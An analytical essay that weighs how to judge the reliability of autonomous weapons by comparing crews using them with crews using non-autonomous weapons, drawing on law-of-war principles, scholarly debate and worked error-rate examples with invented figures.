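# Judging autonomous weapons by the reliability of the people who use them: how human-machine teams are compared with people using non-autonomous systems

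## What is being measured, and against what

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Governments, lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than a decade over whether such weapons can be reliable enough for lawful use. Part of that argument is about whether to measure the machine alone or together with the people who use it, and what to compare the result with.

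In one example task, soldiers hold a checkpoint on a road at night, and a vehicle comes towards them without slowing down. It may carry a bomb, but it may also carry a family who missed the warning signs, a friendly patrol with a dead radio, or enemy soldiers driving in to surrender. The soldiers at the checkpoint have perhaps half a minute to decide whether they are allowed to attack.

Two crews could be given this task. One has an autonomous gun. Cameras and radar track the vehicle, software classifies it, and if the classification is "hostile", the gun fires unless a soldier at a screen stops it in time. Other crew members set the area and hours in which the gun may fire, load it, clean its lenses and repair it. The second crew has a machine gun, binoculars, a signal lamp and a radio. One soldier flashes the lamp, another asks headquarters whether a patrol is out, and a sergeant decides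 whether to fire. Either crew can attack a vehicle it should have left alone or let an attacker through.

Attacking the wrong vehicle may also break the law. Under the principle of distinction, a basic rule of the law of war, attackers may target only enemy fighters and military objects. They must distinguish these from civilians, civilian objects and fighters who are out of action through surrender, wounds or capture. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) reports in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that critics doubt autonomous weapons can make these distinctions reliably.

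### Reliability, accuracy, effectiveness, predictability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require for a stated task, under stated conditions and for a stated time. A reliability figure means little if any of these is missing. For the gun at the checkpoint, the task might be to fire on attackers and nobody else, the conditions might be night, rain and the road's ordinary traffic, and the time might be a single watch from dusk to dawn.

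Accuracy is the share of separate judgements that are right. Some invented numbers show how far it can lie from reliability. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles come up the road in a season and 10 of them are attackers. The software picks out 9 of the 10, and it wrongly marks 20 of the 990 harmless vehicles as hostile. It is right 979 times, an accuracy of 97.9%. (Software that labelled every vehicle harmless would score 99% and let every bomb through, which is one reason to distrust accuracy as a single number: it gives both errors the same weight, and the commoner class swamps the rarer one.)

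The gun's reliability can also be measured over a whole night. The chance that the software sorts any one harmless vehicle correctly is 970/990, or about 0.98. If 30 harmless vehicles pass and the errors are independent, the chance that it marks none of them as hostile is (970/990)^30, or about 0.54. So a system with 97.9% accuracy has only slightly better than an even chance of getting through the night without marking a harmless vehicle for attack. Independence is a simplification, because the same fog or the same model of van can cause a run of errors. In that case, more nights pass without an error than the formula gives, but the remaining nights have several errors each.

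Effectiveness concerns whether a weapon accomplishes its mission. If the checkpoint is meant to keep bombs out of a town, a gun that never errs is still ineffective once the bombers take another road. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this kind, lists reliability, effectiveness and suitability as separate things for testers to assess. Suitability is, roughly, whether a unit can keep the system working in service. A gun that never fires will never hit a family car, but it will also never do its job, and the directive's glossary states that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target.

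A system is predictable to a particular person if that person can tell beforehand what it will do. The engineer who built a gun may foresee behaviour that baffles the soldier who later uses it. Predictable behaviour can also be wrong. Wood's example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of search and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If it is fired where both are transmitting, it may destroy the civilian one, as anyone who knows the missile would expect. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour, blames the people who fired the missile there, and denies that it makes the missile unreliable. On the engineering definition, whether the missile is reliable depends on how the task is stated. It may be highly reliable at "hit the strongest emitter" and, in that place, quite unreliable at "hit the enemy's radar and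 nothing else".

Wood also holds that a system must at least be predictable before anyone can deem it reliable. He allows that assault dogs can be highly reliable even though they are just as opaque as software whose inner workings nobody can follow. A handler can know from long experience how often a dog will do its work without being able to explain how the dog arrives at any one action.

### The weapon and its users

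The definition of an autonomous weapon system used above closely follows the American directive. The 2012 version of the directive used the term "human operator", which the 2023 version shortened to "operator". The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) noted this change, and also that the new text defines an operator as a person. Autonomous weapon systems, under this definition, include weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The gun at the checkpoint is therefore autonomous even though a soldier can stop it, because it does not need the soldier's approval to fire.

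In this comparison, a non-autonomous weapon is one for which a person chooses every target. The rifle is the usual example, but a homing missile also counts if the gunner has picked out the tank to hit. Under the American directive, such a missile is semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons may find and identify possible targets, rank those that an operator has selected, and time the shot. An operator may also select a particular formation of tanks and leave the weapon to engage within it. That case is hard to classify, because a person has chosen the group but the machine chooses the individual tank.

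Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on the orders its operators follow. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article of July 2026, gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission under a supervisor who only has the power to intervene. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the firm's chief executive, the operator must approve each attack. The same aircraft would be an autonomous weapon under one set of orders and a semi-autonomous one under another, so a test result for the Altius cannot be interpreted without knowing which orders the crew was following.

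These definitions may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the press had reported no new text by early October. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes extending the definition beyond individual drones and missiles to the software that assigns their targets. If the Pentagon agreed, the machine being tested could be a network that directs hundreds of weapons.

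A human-machine team is a system together with the people who operate, supervise and maintain it, considered as one unit that does a task. At the checkpoint, this includes both the soldier at the screen and the one who cleans the lenses. Some specialists use the term more narrowly. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the American government, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) call a person and a machine a team only if they pursue the same goal, both affect the situation and coordinate what they do. They call a machine that only takes inputs and carries out its assigned functions a tool. By that standard, a soldier and a rifle are not a team, and whether a soldier and an autonomous gun are one depends on how much they adjust to each other. The broader definition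 is better for comparing two crews because it applies to both.

Wojton and colleagues also state that nobody can predict a team's performance from knowledge of its individual members. They took this premise from earlier research and had no weapon trials to support it; they wrote that teams of this kind had never gone through military test and evaluation. The U.S. Department of Defense already accepts the weaker claim that the interaction between person and machine can itself cause failures. Its policy lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the possible causes of a weapon system's failure, along with software faults and enemy jamming. A soldier misreading a warning and letting the gun fire on a bus would therefore count as a failure of the weapon system.

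That shot would also be a wrongful engagement, an attack on a person or object that the crew should not have attacked, whether civilian, surrendering or friendly. The directive uses a related term, "unintended engagement", for force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to target. If a sergeant mistakes a wedding party for an enemy column and orders the machine gun to fire, the crew hits the vehicles he meant to hit, so the engagement is wrongful but arguably not unintended. People with ordinary weapons make many of their worst mistakes this way, so a comparison that counted only unintended engagements could make the machine-gun crew look more reliable than it is.

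### The word "socio-technical"

A socio-technical evaluation tests a technology together with the people, training, procedures and organisation through which a force uses it. The term "socio-technical" comes from research on coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, published a study of British miners who had switched to the mechanised longwall method. Previously, small groups had organised themselves and done the whole job. The longwall method used machinery on a long coal face and divided the work into separate tasks, done by different men on successive shifts. Psych Safety's *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, an online summary with the same title as the paper, attributes the disappointing results to the loss of the small groups, on which both safety and output had depended.

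The field study had no control group, so we cannot tell how much of the shortfall came from the broken groups and how much from the rock or the machines. Its lasting contribution was its unit of analysis, the production unit treated as a "socio-technical system". Trist, Higgin and colleagues trace this practice to the study in *Organizational Choice* (1963), where they also compare mining methods at several levels of mechanisation. Some of their teams kept the conventional division of labour. In others, called composite, each man had several skills, could take up whatever task came next and drew an equal share of a common wage.

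Applied to the checkpoint, the idea widens the list of things that might explain a wrongful engagement to include how long the soldier has sat at the screen, whether the last crew told the next one about a dirty lens, who has authority to switch the gun off, and training. The American directive requires that operators and commanders have training and doctrine that explain what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

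### The baseline, and four comparisons

A baseline is the performance that a new system is compared with, usually that of the same kind of people using their current equipment, which changes over time. According to CSIS, drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and a single strike by a piloted drone typically takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload, and a commander to make the decision. For a Ukrainian unit, the natural baseline for an autonomous drone would be that group with its piloted drone, rather than a soldier with a rifle. This baseline is also a human-machine team, and it can fail in its own ways.

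People who ask whether an autonomous weapon is "reliable enough" may have any of four comparisons in mind. Wood argues for the last one in the table.

| Comparison | Question it answers | At the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Machine against specification | Does the machine perform as the buyer demanded? | On recorded footage, does the software stay under the permitted number of errors? |
| Machine against unaided person | Who does this one job better, the machine or a person? | On the same footage, who sorts the vehicles with fewer errors, the software or a soldier? |
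| Team against machine alone | Do the people improve the machine's results or worsen them? | Does the gun make fewer errors with a soldier at the stop button than without one? |
| People with the autonomous system against people with the non-autonomous one | Does a unit do the task better with the new weapon than with the old? | With the same traffic, which crew makes fewer errors? |

The second and fourth comparisons differ in what the people have to work with, though they are easy to confuse because both seem to set machines against people. The unaided person in the second sees only what the camera saw, while the machine-gun crew in the fourth has a lamp, a radio, a sergeant and a procedure, and can make the driver do something informative, such as brake.

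All four can lead to different verdicts on the same weapon. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the buyer permits 30 errors per 1,000 vehicles, counting both kinds of error together. The software makes 21, as in the example above. A soldier who judges from the footage alone makes 40. The crew with the autonomous gun makes 25, because the soldier at the screen sometimes stops the gun when it was right. The crew with the machine gun makes 15, because the lamp and the radio clear up cases that no camera could. On these figures, the software meets its specification and makes fewer errors than the unaided soldier, but its operators make the results slightly worse, and the unit would do better to keep the old weapon. If the crew with the machine gun made 35 errors instead, the unit should prefer the autonomous gun, although nothing about that gun or its crew would have changed.

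## The argument for judging the weapon and its users together

Comparing software with a soldier on the same footage is much easier than comparing two whole crews on the same road, so the harder comparison needs a justification. Wood offers one in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, replying to critics who doubt that autonomous weapons can meet the principle of distinction. These critics argue that an attack with a weapon that cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected ones is indiscriminate, so nobody may use autonomous weapons.

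Wood replies that the critics treat reliability as a simple quantity that belongs to the weapon. His own argument has these steps (the numbering is not his):

1. How often a weapon fails depends on where people use it and what for.
2. Nobody can deem a system reliable unless its behaviour is at least predictable.
3. How predictable a system is depends on who is doing the predicting.
4. Reliability therefore depends partly on the user.
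5. Users also affect how well a weapon works, through skill and upkeep.
6. An autonomous weapon has more people behind it than a rifle does, so users have more to affect.
7. The right question is therefore whether a weapon is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user, and the right comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using non-autonomous ones.

The claim about place and task is the safest of these. Wood supports it with the example of a rifle, using reliability in its narrowest sense, how seldom the rifle jams. Soldiers can expect the fewest jams in a temperate forest, more in a tropical forest, more still in a swamp, and the most in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make a reliable rifle unreliable within an hour. A specialised weapon with poor average reliability may be the best one available in the place it was designed for. If a single score cannot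 describe how often a rifle jams, it is unlikely to describe how well an autonomous gun classifies vehicles.

A critic could accept all of this and still hold that autonomous weapons fail at distinction in every place and for every task. The philosopher Maciek Zając, who opposes a universal ban, gives a counterexample in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024), in which unmanned fighters attack aircraft inside a zone closed to civilian traffic. Every aircraft there is military, and a crew in combat beyond visual range can surrender only by bailing out. He therefore sees no reason to expect violations of the law of war as long as the fighters stay in the zone and attack only aircraft. The zone may contain friendly aircraft, though, and shooting one down would be a wrongful engagement even if it harmed no civilian, so the example is stronger as a reply to the legal objection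 than as evidence of reliability.

### Does reliability depend on the user?

A dog's owner can often predict what it will do when a stranger cannot. Wood uses this example to show that predictability varies from person to person, which is plainly right. The problem is extending this claim to reliability. Suppose the dog bites one visitor in fifty, and its owner knows which visitors it dislikes but the neighbour does not. If either of them merely stands in the garden and watches, the dog still bites one visitor in fifty. The owner's knowledge changes the number of bites only if the owner acts on it, for example by holding the dog's collar when the postman arrives.

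"Predictable" can mean either that someone can foresee a particular output or that they know how often a kind of output occurs. An artillery officer cannot tell which shell in a batch will fail to explode. But if tests of similar shells produced two duds in every hundred, the officer can predict the number of duds in a long bombardment fairly well.

If a system is predictable only when users can foresee each output, many reliable systems are not predictable, including assault dogs, which Wood grants in a footnote are highly reliable. If it is enough that somebody knows the failure rate, users differ in what they know about the rate, but the rate stays the same. A gun that fails only once in 10,000 uses is just as reliable in the hands of a soldier who knows nothing about it, although that soldier has no good grounds for relying on it. Wood writes that a system must be predictable to be "deemed"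 reliable. That is true, but only as a claim about who is entitled to trust the weapon.

So the inference from predictability fails, but its conclusion is still true for the simpler reason that users affect what happens. Wood compares a random person firing a rifle in a laboratory with a trained marine firing one in the desert. The marine may well do better despite the desert conditions, because the marine regularly clears sand from the breach and takes care to keep more out.

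Knowledge can have the same effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the autonomous gun at the checkpoint wrongly marks 1% of harmless vehicles as hostile on clear nights and 10% in fog, and that 200 of a season's 1,000 harmless vehicles arrive in fog. A crew unaware of the problem can expect 8 wrong markings on clear nights and 20 in fog, or 28 in all. A crew that knows about it closes the road in fog and can expect 8. The software and its two error rates are the same for both crews, but the informed crew avoids using the gun in the conditions where it does badly. A fair comparison would also have to count the road closures.

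That crew could act only because somebody had measured how well the gun worked in fog, so tests of the machine alone are still useful. Wood accepts that testing establishes some basic level of reliability for nearly every device, and his treatment of the anti-radiation missile depends on that. If reliability belonged only to the crew and the missile together, he could say that they performed badly together, but he could not blame the crew rather than the missile.

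Two accidents with non-autonomous weapons are better evidence than the dog example for measuring the whole team. M. L. Cummings, a professor of robotics and former U.S. Navy fighter pilot, describes both in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In May 1999 an American aircraft dropped a GPS-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. A test of the bomb would have found no fault, because the mistake came from the planners' faulty maps and their review process had missed it.

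In April 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on an American radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters did not know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors among the causes. Testing the pilots with pictures of helicopters might have shown how easily pilots confuse the two types, but it would not have shown that one controller could fail to pass information to another on the same aircraft.

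These are single cases that Cummings picked because they went badly, so they show that teams fail in this way but not how often. With an autonomous weapon, more people are in a position to make such mistakes. Wood compares a functional rifleman, who is one person with a rifle, to a functional robotic rifleman, which needs at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist, as well as people to transport it and run its communications. If the enemy jams the link, the outcome depends on how quickly this team responds. Wood has no figures for how much any of these people matter. That is a reason to include them in a trial, since nobody yet knows which of them a tester could safely leave out.

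### Faults the crew cannot correct, and who gets the blame

The crew that closed the road in fog had a warning, but some faults occur without one. Cummings shows that a deep-learning program was confused by a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine when they were in unusual positions, such as a bus lying on its side, rather than ordinary ones. Engineers, she writes, could not predict when such a program would misidentify something and did not know how to test it for possible errors. Her low opinion of computer vision dates from 2019 and doesn't show what current software can recognise, but software that makes fewer errors does not necessarily make more predictable ones. Speed also matters, because even an attentive person needs about half a second to notice a problem and react. If a gun classifies a target and fires faster than that, the soldier at the stop button cannot prevent the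 shot.

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, answers that people can make a system's operation more predictable, even if some of its processes are unpredictable, by restricting what it may engage, choosing its ammunition, and limiting the area and time in which it operates. His earlier article gives the example of a fully autonomous system that clears an enemy trench within a narrow time window, without live supervision. He compares this with shelling the trench, where the gunners make no further judgements while they fire.

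Such limits work well if everything inside them is a lawful target. At the checkpoint they would not help much, because family cars and car bombs come up the same road at the same hours. Even a trench may hold wounded soldiers or soldiers trying to surrender.

Still, the objection is not a reason to stop judging the weapon and its users together, because a fault that no crew can correct will appear in every crew's results. It does refute the idea that good users can always make up for a bad machine. Wood comes close to that idea when he writes that a "less reliable" weapon may not be unreliable as such if its users understand its limits and respond to them.

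A related worry is that emphasising users makes it too easy to blame them. When combatants use an autonomous weapon beyond its capabilities, Wood holds that they failed to choose the right weapon, not that the system failed. A manufacturer could give the same defence after almost any accident. Cummings reports that the United States indemnified weapon makers against battlefield accidents, and she wanted this policy banned, especially for autonomous weapons.

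Wood does add that a system's limitations are neither a justification nor an excuse, and only show where combatants may use it. Although this prevents a commander from blaming the weapon, its maker can still blame the commander.

A trial with several crews would better show whether an error comes from the crew or the weapon. If fifteen crews out of twenty misread a warning light, the fault probably lies with the light, whereas if only one does, the fault is probably in that crew's training. Pentagon policy allows an error like the first to be blamed on the weapon, because it counts faulty interaction between people and machines as a cause of weapon failure.

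Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" at two layers, strategic and design. At the strategic layer, people certify before the attack that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. At the design layer, the makers and the military must show that the weapon can identify and engage such a target with a higher chance of success than a human. In her view, the Tomahawk cruise missile passes when the target is fixed and well mapped. It can strike from over 1,000 miles away with an accuracy of metres, and its scene-matching does not use machine learning. Few targets are fixed and well mapped, and for those that move or appear suddenly, she would require proof that the weapon is significantly better than humans at identifying the target and responding to events within the rules of engagement in similar circumstances.

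This is nominally a test of the weapon, but much depends on who the humans are. In similar circumstances they would normally have aircraft, radar and controllers, as the F-15 pilots did. If Cummings means people with that support, she and Wood require nearly the same trial and differ mainly over what the certificate may cover. In Wood's view, testers who had watched expert operators on a test range could not certify the weapon for use by tired recruits in a city.

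### Soldier against machine

Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, who work on international law and military technology, argue in *Beyond the Ban* that the central question is whether autonomous weapons will ever comply with the law of war better than human soldiers. They complain that nobody has compared the two systematically. They propose that researchers list the cognitive tasks that each legal principle involves, then establish how well machines and soldiers perform each task now, estimate how much either could improve, and map the situations in which machines or soldiers do better.

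One scenario is a parked truck with building supplies. A combatant has to recognise it as a vehicle, then as a truck and not a tank, then as civilian, and finally recognise that the load is not ammunition. The other scenario, from the war in Afghanistan, is a group of women cutting grass with sickles. American soldiers killed one of the women and injured four, all five aged between six and seventeen. The soldiers had inferred hostile intent from earlier attacks in the area. They had mistaken the sickles for guns, and had taken the women for men because they saw no headscarves, which the women were using to carry the grass.

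Trabucco and Heller cite experiments in which people who had the opportunity to use a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. They point out that a machine would not make this mistake merely because it was armed. But a different weapon would not have removed every cause of the shooting. The soldiers expected enemies in that field because of the earlier attacks, and the people who decide where to send an autonomous weapon and what it may treat as hostile would have expected them too. Testing only how well soldiers and machines recognise sickles would show an advantage for the machine that its users' decisions might undo. Comparing crews task by task is a good way to find out why one does worse than another, but establishing that it does worse requires comparing their overall results.

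Their figures for human error also need care because they are shares of losses, which depend on how much damage the enemy did. In Operation Desert Storm, friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 Bradley fighting vehicles and Abrams tanks that the Americans lost, or 77%. With only 8 vehicles lost to other causes, 27 mistakes were enough to make up most of the total. To calculate an error rate, one would also have to know how often gunners had a friendly vehicle in their sights and held their fire.

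The dispute over what kind of human to use as a baseline is sharper. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accuses critics of comparing machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls anger and fear. He argues that decades of psychological research show no such soldier exists, least of all in combat. Critics expect machines to miss feigned surrender, but Heller observes that fighters would have stopped using it long ago if human soldiers generally saw through it. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, two of the critics he cites, describe the usual standard as a "competent and conscientious human soldier", who is well short of perfect but may be well above average.

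The choice between these baselines can decide the result. At the checkpoint, the autonomous gun's crew made more errors than a machine-gun crew that made 15, but fewer than one that made 35. Heller is right that anyone predicting what will happen when a force changes weapons needs to use the force's actual crews as the baseline.

But a force can also train and equip its crews better, and an autonomous weapon's lead over a poor crew proves little until somebody has tried to improve the crew. If a week's training with the lamp and the radio would cut the weaker machine-gun crew's errors from 35 to 20, the autonomous gun's lead over the untrained crew is no reason to buy it. Heller doubts that training can do much about cognitive bias in combat, because the known methods rely on slow, deliberate thought. That may be so, but better procedures and equipment can also reduce errors, and they don't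 require crews to think more slowly.

Heller concludes that, in obeying the law of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution". He rejects live human control because operators trust the machine too much or too little and cannot stay alert for hours. He adopts Cummings's certification instead. The people who program and activate a weapon make their decisions before the battle, when they have time to think. They are still part of the human-machine team, so his proposal changes when people act but still includes them in what is measured. Having time to think does not guarantee a good decision, however. According to Cummings, teams of analysts typically plan strikes on fixed targets days or weeks ahead, and the bombing of the Chinese embassy was a strike of this kind.

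Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Neil Renic, an ethicist, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), they reply that Heller has replaced one idealisation with another and now compares flawed humans with an ideal machine. They trace his accuracy figure of 94.78% to the company material of a Chinese firm whose software sorts photographs of consumer goods, and his figure of nearly 95% to a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Trabucco and Heller also rely on the second product. Neither figure is evidence of how accurate such software would be on a battlefield, where people hide, weather interferes and the enemy tries to deceive the software.

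Schwarz and Renic want to judge a system by what it does in use. They cite Project Maven, an American programme whose software nominates targets for a person to approve. Personnel have approved as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Because a person approves every target, Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the American directive, but it shows how much a force can change the human's job without eliminating it. If both sides of the comparison must be as they really are, we should compare crews at work, which is Wood's comparison. Schwarz and Renic do not draw that conclusion. They doubt that comparing humans and machines side by side is productive at all. They expect war with autonomous weapons to become less humane, but that forecast, too, is not based on a comparison of crews.

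They also deny that effectiveness is the only standard for judging warfare, because a machine cannot understand what it means to kill someone. This objection would be just as strong if the autonomous gun never made an error. Heller agrees that such arguments cannot be rebutted and that one either accepts their premises or rejects them.

### Better than the old weapon, or good enough

The crew with the autonomous gun may make fewer errors than the crew with the machine gun and still make too many. The examples of the rifle, the dog and the marine show that a reliability figure should be specific to a task, a place and a crew. The 2024 argument therefore supports measuring the team, but it does not explain why the result should be compared with that of people using other weapons rather than with a fixed limit.

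Wood (2026) gives a legal reason. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians, and this requires them to compare their options. His example is an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians, including cleaners and secretaries, usually work inside, and a few dozen more work in the office building next door. Wood supposes that the target's military value would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker has a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, and a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very well and weapons moderately well. The drone will probably shoot three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

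Wood holds that the attacker may use the drone and, other things being equal, must use it. The obvious objection is that the bomb kills the secretaries incidentally, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood answers that the principle of distinction governs attacks, not weapons, and that in either case the attack is on the command centre. The drone is not an agent, so it cannot attack anyone. It carries out a process that a person started, and does so with more discrimination than a bomb, which has none.

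He acknowledges that this reading of the law is controversial. The result depends on counting the whole deployment as a single attack. If each of the drone's engagements counts as an attack, then three to five of them are attacks on civilians, and the fact that the bomb would have killed more people no longer counts in the drone's favor. A trial could show how many civilians the drone shoots, but not which way of counting is correct.

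The attacker in this example also has only two options. If soldiers could storm the building, or if the attacker could wait until the cleaners and secretaries had gone home, the drone would have to be compared with better alternatives than the bomb. The attacker knows roughly how many mistakes the drone will make, but not which people it will mistake for soldiers. Wood's later test, whether a system is "predictable enough for a particular mission", therefore requires only knowledge of error rates, which the 2024 argument had conflated with foresight.

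Some legal limits apply however bad the alternatives are. Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, including any attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the drone would instead kill 25 civilians and the bomb 40, with the limit still at twenty, the attacker could use neither, even though the drone would be the better weapon. Wood accepts such limits. He also holds that nobody may use a weapon that would guarantee the death of every enemy fighter. An autonomous weapon must be able to recognise people who are out of action, or its users must deploy it in a way that spares them, for example for a single strike.

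The law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers whom an attacker should, in the circumstances, recognise as out of action, and it judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Wood infers that an infantryman in a trench has to notice wounds that the pilot of a fast aircraft does not. A force that replaced its infantry with a drone that sees less might then have a weaker legal duty. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher whom Heller quotes, insists that an army owes surrendering soldiers no less when it sends a robot than when it sends a person. The duty to choose the less harmful weapon does not clearly prevent this loss of protection, because the wording Wood quotes from Article 57 concerns civilians. Comparing crews could at least reveal the loss if the testers count every wounded or surrendering person whom either crew attacks, including those whom the crew with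 the worse view had no duty to recognise.

Zając argues that people who want to use a particular design must prove that it complies with the law of war, in tests that realistically reproduce the environment and the intended way of using the weapon. If it fails, in his view, they should not field it. He suspects that many designs will fail, especially those that rely on machine learning, and that armed forces and manufacturers may then press for a lower standard. His tests include the users, as Wood's comparison does, but a design cannot pass them just by performing better than the weapon it would replace.

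Anyone claiming that the autonomous gun at the checkpoint is reliable enough would therefore have to state how often crews with a certain training, on a certain kind of road and over a certain period, attacked people they should have left alone. They would also have to state that similar crews, properly trained with the machine gun, did so more often under the same conditions, and give grounds for thinking that the lower rate was still within the law for that mission. Applying the claim to a market street would require new evidence. This way of judging reliability counts against critics who hold that no autonomous weapon could ever be reliable enough, and equally against a manufacturer who calls its gun reliable without specifying the crew, the place and the task.

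## Calculating a team's error rate from its parts

Testers can measure a crew's error rate by watching it work and counting the errors. They can also calculate the rate from separate figures for the machine and the operator, which helps them see where the errors come from and how the rate would change if one of the figures changed.

For a yes-or-no decision, the calculation takes one line. The machine classifies a vehicle as a target or not, and the operator either lets that answer stand or overrides it. With only two possible answers, an override makes a wrong answer right and a right answer wrong. So the team ends up wrong in two cases: the machine errs and the operator misses it, or the machine is right and the operator overrides it. These cannot both happen in the same decision, so their probabilities add up:

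team error = (machine error × share of errors the operator misses) + (machine correct × share of correct outputs wrongly overridden)

This is the team error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong after both machine and operator have acted.

Suppose that machine A errs in 10% of its decisions. Its operators catch 70% of the errors and wrongly override 5% of the correct outputs. Machine B errs in only 5%, but its operators catch just 20% of the errors, and they also wrongly override 5% of the correct outputs. People doing the same task with the non-autonomous weapon err in 8% of decisions. All these figures are invented. Over 1,000 decisions, they give:

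| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 100 | 50 |
| Errors the operators catch | 70 | 10 |
| Errors the operators miss | 30 | 40 |
| Correct outputs the operators wrongly override | 45 | 47.5 |
| Team's errors | 75 (7.5%) | 87.5 (8.75%) |

B is twice as good as A by the usual measure, so a buyer who tested only the machines would choose B. But the team using B performs worse than both the team using A and the people using the old weapon.

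Operators might catch fewer of B's errors because a better machine no longer makes the easy mistakes, and the ones it still makes may be hard for people too. Operators who rarely see errors may also stop looking for them.

Overrides reduce a team's errors only if the right ones outnumber the wrong ones. A's operators make 70 right overrides and 45 wrong ones, while B's make 10 and 47.5. In general, the operators' catch rate divided by their rate of wrong overrides must be greater than the machine's correct decisions divided by its errors. For A, the first ratio is 14 and the second is 9, so the operators reduce errors. For B, the ratios are 4 and 19, so the operators increase them. If B's operators caught 70% of its errors, their ratio would rise to 14 and the team would err in 6.25% of decisions, which is better than A's team but worse than B alone. If a machine erred in just 1% of decisions,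 operators with a 70% catch rate would reduce errors only if they wrongly overrode fewer than about 0.7% of its correct outputs.

Intervention frequency, a common measure of human-machine teams, does not distinguish right overrides from wrong ones. It measures how often the operator interacts with the machine. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2020) list it in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, though they found no agreed set of measures for such teams. If we count only overrides, A's operators intervene 115 times in 1,000 decisions and B's 57.5 times. B's operators are wrong in more than four out of five interventions, but a tester who saw only the lower count might conclude that B needs less correction. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, avoids this problem by sorting changes to an AI's answer into good and bad switches.

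Studies have also found results like B's. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people combined with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. We can't predict from that average how a particular gun crew would do.

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) show another way a more accurate machine can make a worse team. They simulate a user who accepts a recommendation when the machine is confident enough and otherwise solves the problem alone. In their main experiments, the user never errs. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and solving the problem alone takes off half a point. The user should therefore accept any recommendation in which the machine has at least 75% confidence. Below that level, the machine's errors do no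 harm because the user solves the problem instead, so the machine's accuracy matters only when it is confident.

They then trained models to improve the team's expected utility instead of the model's accuracy. On one artificial dataset, a simple model's accuracy fell from about 86% to 69%, while expected utility rose from 0.52 to just over 0.6. Expected utility depends on the probabilities the model itself assigns. When Bansal and colleagues scored the actual right and wrong answers instead, the team's utility fell on all four real datasets, which concerned credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. No people took part. The experiments therefore show that the most accurate machine need not be the best partner, but they are weak evidence that giving up accuracy can produce a better one.

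### Machine B without its overrides

B alone would err in 5% of decisions, a lower rate than either team or the people with the old weapon. On these figures alone, the force might seem better off buying B and disconnecting the override button.

If the figures are right, the conditions in service match those of the test, and all errors are equally bad, then the operators' overrides do harm. The force should then make a change, for example by retraining the operators, redesigning the display, allowing overrides only for stated reasons, or ending overrides altogether.

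But each of those conditions may not hold. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, advise engineers to compare a system's accuracy on the data used to build and check it with its accuracy in the environment where people will use it. They also ask whether performance degrades gracefully near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for, and B's 5% figure doesn't show this or how accuracy differs between the two settings.

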